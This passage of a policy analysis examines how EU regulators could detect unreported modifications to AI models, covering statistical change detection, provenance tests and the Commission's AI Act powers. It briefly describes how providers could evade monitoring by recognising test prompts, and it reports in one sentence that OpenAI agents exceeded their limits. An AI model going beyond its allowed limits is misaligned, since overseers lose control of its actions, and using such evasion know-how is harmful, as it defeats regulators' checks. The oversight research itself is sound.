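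Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that matters to the overall assessment. Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets both conditions, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

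The Code provides a stronger check, since the AI Office receives the Model Reports and the Commission can fine providers that break the underlying law. However, the AI Office won't receive an updated report if the developer decides a change is immaterial. The six-monthly update limits this problem for the most capable models, but the developer can skip that update too if it judges that nothing has changed.

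Signatories must keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask each provider for a list of the updates it considered immaterial, with the test results behind each decision, and examine a sample. This would add little work for developers who already run automated tests on each release, and the AI Office could easily spot updates with no supporting results.

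Regulators could also set minimum triggers for reassessment and let developers reassess more often. For example, a provider might have to reassess a model whenever its refusal rate for weapons requests fell by a set amount, or when it gained a tool that the last assessment didn't cover. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar structure. Its fixed triggers required comprehensive testing, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order more testing but had no stated power to waive what the triggers required. That structure is worth keeping, although the policy's measure, effective compute, was too narrow.

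## Detecting modifications that nobody has reported

The AI Office can ask a developer to justify an update only if it knows about the update. A hosting company can quietly quantise an open-weight model to save money. A developer can replace the model behind its online service and keep the old name, and a start-up can fine-tune someone else's model and claim to have trained its own. An outsider who suspects one of these needs to find out whether a model has changed or was derived from another one.

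Anyone with an account can collect the text an online model produces, but far fewer outsiders can get its token probabilities, weights or training records.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same source. One set comes from a reference, such as the weights Meta published for a Llama model, or the same online service at an earlier date. The other comes from the endpoint under suspicion, meaning the address at which a company serves a particular model. The test has five steps:

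1. Choose 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues asked for continuations of short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each source, up to 50 tokens long and at the same temperature.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Combine the average counts into one statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
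5. Work out how often so large a value would arise if both sets came from the same model.

The statistic is:

MMD = average match within the reference + average match within the endpoint − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers match at 14, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at 10. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to 0. For the fifth step, the tester can shuffle the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

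With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text). It was much weaker at distinguishing weights stored with 16 bits from the same weights stored with 32. After one pass of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 code examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess the fine-tuning data.

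In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, for four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, and 11 did. Perplexity ran four of these and Amazon Bedrock ran three. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

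Some of the 11 endpoints may still have been running Meta's unaltered weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large MMD values between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributes them to differences in the software running the model. In the paper's trials on smaller quantised models, the test's power stayed below 20%.

### Prompts where two answers tie

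One audit is cheap, but auditing one endpoint every hour costs about $146 a year at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper method called B3IT, which also needs only text.

At a temperature of zero, a model should always output its most likely next token. For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost equally likely, and rounding and small fluctuations on the server determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the weights usually moves their probabilities far enough apart that the model outputs the same token every time.

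The tester first sends random one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one distinct answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each and uses the answers as a reference. In every later check, the tester sends the five prompts three times each and needs only the first token of each answer.

If two tokens are still tied, three samples in a row will match a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses will. All five prompts would do this by chance in about one check in 1,000, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. Hourly checks would still produce about nine of these false alarms a year, so a tester should wait to see whether an apparent change lasts.

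Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. Eight endpoints changed. Public records directly confirm only one of these cases, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

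The method needs suitable prompts, and in a separate survey of 131 endpoints, the researchers found none for about a fifth. It also fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

Frequent checks create another statistical problem, because someone who repeats an ordinary significance test often enough will eventually get a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that avoids this. It sends a fixed set of prompts and adds up the evidence with a statistic that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

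### Tracking token probabilities

A token shows only which option the model chose, whereas probabilities show how close the alternatives were. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the answer. These fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average ten requests from each period and calculate:

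S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They then shuffle the requests, as in the text test, to find out whether S is larger than chance would produce.

The researchers compared the methods on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. Some versions were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps, one example at a time, and others had weights removed or random noise added. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

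| Method | What the tester needs | AUC | Cost per year of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT figure comes from the later study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. In that study, Model Equality Testing did better at a temperature of zero, with an AUC of 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. B3IT scored 0.87 even for models fine-tuned for a single step.

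All the methods in the 2025 study had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. After one step, LoRA had moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning had. But the study used a very low learning rate, and real LoRA fine-tunes normally take far more than one step, so most would probably be easier to detect.

Log-probability tracking is the cheapest method in the table, but the researchers could get probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many were real. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

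A company could evade such monitoring by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the old model. Hourly requests containing only the letter "x" are easy to recognise. Testers could vary and lengthen their prompts, but this would cost more. Companies can also make monitoring more expensive without trying to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although the researchers needed only one.

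If a tester has the reference model's weights, the service doesn't need to return probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes an earlier test of this kind. For each prompt, the tester draws one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the local model gives each one. If the two models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks over many prompts. If they usually rank near the bottom, the service is probably running something else.

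### Establishing descent from outputs

Change detectors are of little use when a start-up releases a fine-tuned model under a new name, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. The tester has to look for the model it was fine-tuned from instead.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another using only the text they produce. The tester sends short random prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models, and counts how often the child's first token matches each of the others. The tester concludes that the child descends from the suspected parent only if their match rate is significantly higher than the child's match rate with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons. For example, if the child matched the suspected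 parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and no control on more than 30%, the gap would be far too large to be chance.

The researchers ran the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using 3,000 prompts per model. Of the relationships the test reported, 90% to 95% were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones (its recall). Using more prompts increased recall but reduced precision, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. The researchers got similar results with only 500 prompts when they chose those on which the known models disagreed most.

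The error rates depend heavily on the controls. With only four control models chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models. Two medical models can give similar answers because they learned from similar texts, so a medical model needs other medical models as controls.

None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test cases in which a company deliberately disguises a model's origin. Work on tracing a model's ancestry also tends to use cases in which nobody is hiding anything. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for all of a model's ancestors after several rounds of fine-tuning. It takes its correct answers from models whose makers name the base model on Hugging Face, which a company hiding a model's origin wouldn't do.

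### Establishing descent from weights

Weights give much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the order of the hidden units in a layer being arbitrary. A developer could swap unit 17 with unit 900, together with their connections, and the model would give the same answers. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit in that layer. Fine-tuning leaves the order intact, so a resemblance between units in the same positions is evidence that the models share an origin.

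The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once, and checks whether the paired units are in the same order. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on through thousands of units, independent training can't plausibly explain the match. If the training method treats all units alike, as common methods do, the test's false alarm rate is exactly what the tester sets.

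Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's original training, or 37.5% of the original amount. The tests therefore identified the model's origin even after a modification large enough to exceed the European Commission's one-third criterion. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

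A modifier could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so the researchers developed a second test that first lines up the units by their activity. Unlike the first test, it has no guaranteed false alarm rate, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models it behaved much as if it did. It also works between models of different designs, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test still identified related models after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

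Neither test is meant to detect distillation. A student model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent even if it learned everything from its teacher's answers. Comparing outputs might reveal the resemblance, but a student would be hard to distinguish from a model trained on similar data.

Training records could settle such cases because they show which weights a training run started from, which data it used and which model generated any synthetic examples. But a company can leave things out of its records or falsify them, so a regulator that has both the records and the weights should check one against the other. For example, records that describe training from scratch are wrong if the weights match another company's unit for unit.

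### From an alert to an assessment

None of these tests shows that a modification is significant. A change detector shows that outputs differ by more than chance, and a provenance test shows which model another was derived from. A harmless fine-tune for sorting invoices and one that removes the model's refusals both have the same parent, so a provenance test doesn't distinguish them.

The more sensitive a detector is, the more harmless changes it will find. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish new weights from new chips or new software. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change to the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, because the probabilities stayed the same. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of resellers who pass requests on to official models, notes that outputs depend on the model, its settings and the provider's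 software.

Changes outside a model's weights can still affect users. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. That year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

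The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide either. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints, the MMD between them explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test.

A change detected through cheap monitoring should lead to an assessment, not directly to legal duties. The developers of log-probability tracking suggest a similar arrangement, in which frequent, inexpensive checks trigger more thorough investigations. The difficulty is the number of alerts. Their data imply 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the B3IT results imply about 2.4. A regulator that monitored 1,000 endpoints with B3IT would spend around $2,200 a year and receive between 860 and 2,400 alerts. If it ordered a €20,000 comparison after each alert, the comparisons would cost at least €17 million a year.

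A few inexpensive steps would reduce the number of full comparisons a regulator has to run. When a model's answers appear to change, the regulator could first check that the change persists, then ask the provider whether it had altered the weights, the system prompt or only the software. It could also run a short set of safety prompts, and reserve a full comparison for models whose answers had become more dangerous or whose provider couldn't explain the change.

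By then the old model may no longer be available. A record of how it responded to the letter "x" doesn't show whether it used to refuse requests for help with weapons. The regulator should therefore run the safety prompts when it begins monitoring and keep the answers.

Change detectors have an advantage over safety tests when a model misbehaves only if a prompt contains a particular cue. Fine-tuning on one subject often shifts a model's probabilities on others, so a detector may notice the change even if none of its prompts contain the cue. It won't reveal the cue, but if a capable model has changed and neither its provider nor the safety tests can explain why, the regulator has a good reason to keep looking.

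### What the Commission can demand

Outside tests can give a regulator grounds for suspicion, but the regulator usually needs legal powers to get the weights and training records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply its documentation and any other information needed to show compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

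The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request the source code and access to the model through the company's online service or other technical means. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can also demand corrective steps and impose fines.

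The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It can alert the Commission under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Researchers who monitor endpoints could pass their findings to the panel. The AI Office has also introduced confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and an employee who knows about a secret fine-tune may be a better source than any statistical test.

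An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training
- the kinds of input and output
- results on tests of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- impact on the EU market through the model's reach, presumed once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
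- the number of registered end users

A model modified with little compute could meet several of these criteria because it inherits its size and most of its abilities from the original. But none of them directly concerns what a model tends to do, so a model that had only stopped refusing dangerous requests would be assessed much as it was before. The Commission can update the list through a delegated act, and safety-related propensities would be a sensible addition.

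These powers don't fully cover unreported modifications, because Articles 91 and 92 are aimed at providers and a company that fine-tunes a model with little compute can reply that it isn't one. The Commission might then have to show that the change was significant before it could request the information it needs to determine that. It could question the original provider instead, but that provider may not know about the modification. Extending Article 91 to anyone who places a modified general-purpose model on the market would solve this without giving every modifier a provider's full duties.

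The Commission received its powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them to send formal requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

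The AI Office could identify those 30 companies because the summaries were missing. An unreported modification leaves no such obvious sign, so of the known questions in the requests, the one about monitoring after release is the most relevant to detecting one.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their limits. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Neither article mentions an evaluation under Article 92 or a designation under Annex XIII. The test environments could help most in finding unreported changes, because the Commission could then compare models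 without relying on the provider's own results.

### A repository and a register

Any such comparison requires the original model, which outsiders can't access if the model is closed. Hacker and Holweg propose to fill this gap with their voluntary repository of original models. The Act's existing database contains only descriptions of high-risk systems, not the models themselves. The new repository would hold the models' weights but not their training data, which are too large and sensitive.

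Hacker and Holweg add an incentive for providers to take part. If a provider hadn't deposited its original model and a modified version harmed somebody, a court could presume that the original was at fault. The provider could rebut this with documentation, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. They accept that the presumption would need new legislation.

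They also propose a second voluntary register, in which companies that modify models would record the main features of the modified versions. This would help honest companies learn from one another, and if a base model turned out to be faulty, a regulator could see whether it had many descendants. The register would do little to expose companies that hide their modifications, since they can stay out of it. The presumption of fault doesn't help either, because it falls on the original provider. A better incentive would be a similar presumption against modifiers who don't register, supported by provenance tests that show which models those modifiers started from.

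The repository's greatest drawback may be the security risk. Hacker and Holweg discuss trade secrets, but a central store of the most capable closed models would also attract thieves. Someone who stole the weights would get a model that was very expensive to train, could remove its safeguards with a little fine-tuning, and could share copies that nobody could recall. One break-in could expose several companies' models. The risk is practical, since the incidents behind the Commission's warning included the breach at the model host Hugging Face.

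This objection hardly applies to open-weight models, because their weights are already public. A repository would still be useful, since companies can delete or replace their files.

Providers of closed models could keep the weights and deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. Changing even one weight produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. In a dispute, the provider would have to produce the original files, and the regulator could check them against the code and run its tests on the provider's premises or in a secure environment. The law would have to require providers to keep the old files, because otherwise they could claim to have lost them.

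A hash doesn't prove that the online service runs the deposited model. In principle, a provider could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, but according to the log-probability study, one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. For now it would be more practical to deposit the original model's answers and token probabilities for a large set of prompts, some kept secret from the provider. The AI Office could then send the same prompts to the service at unpredictable times and compare the results, without holding the weights.
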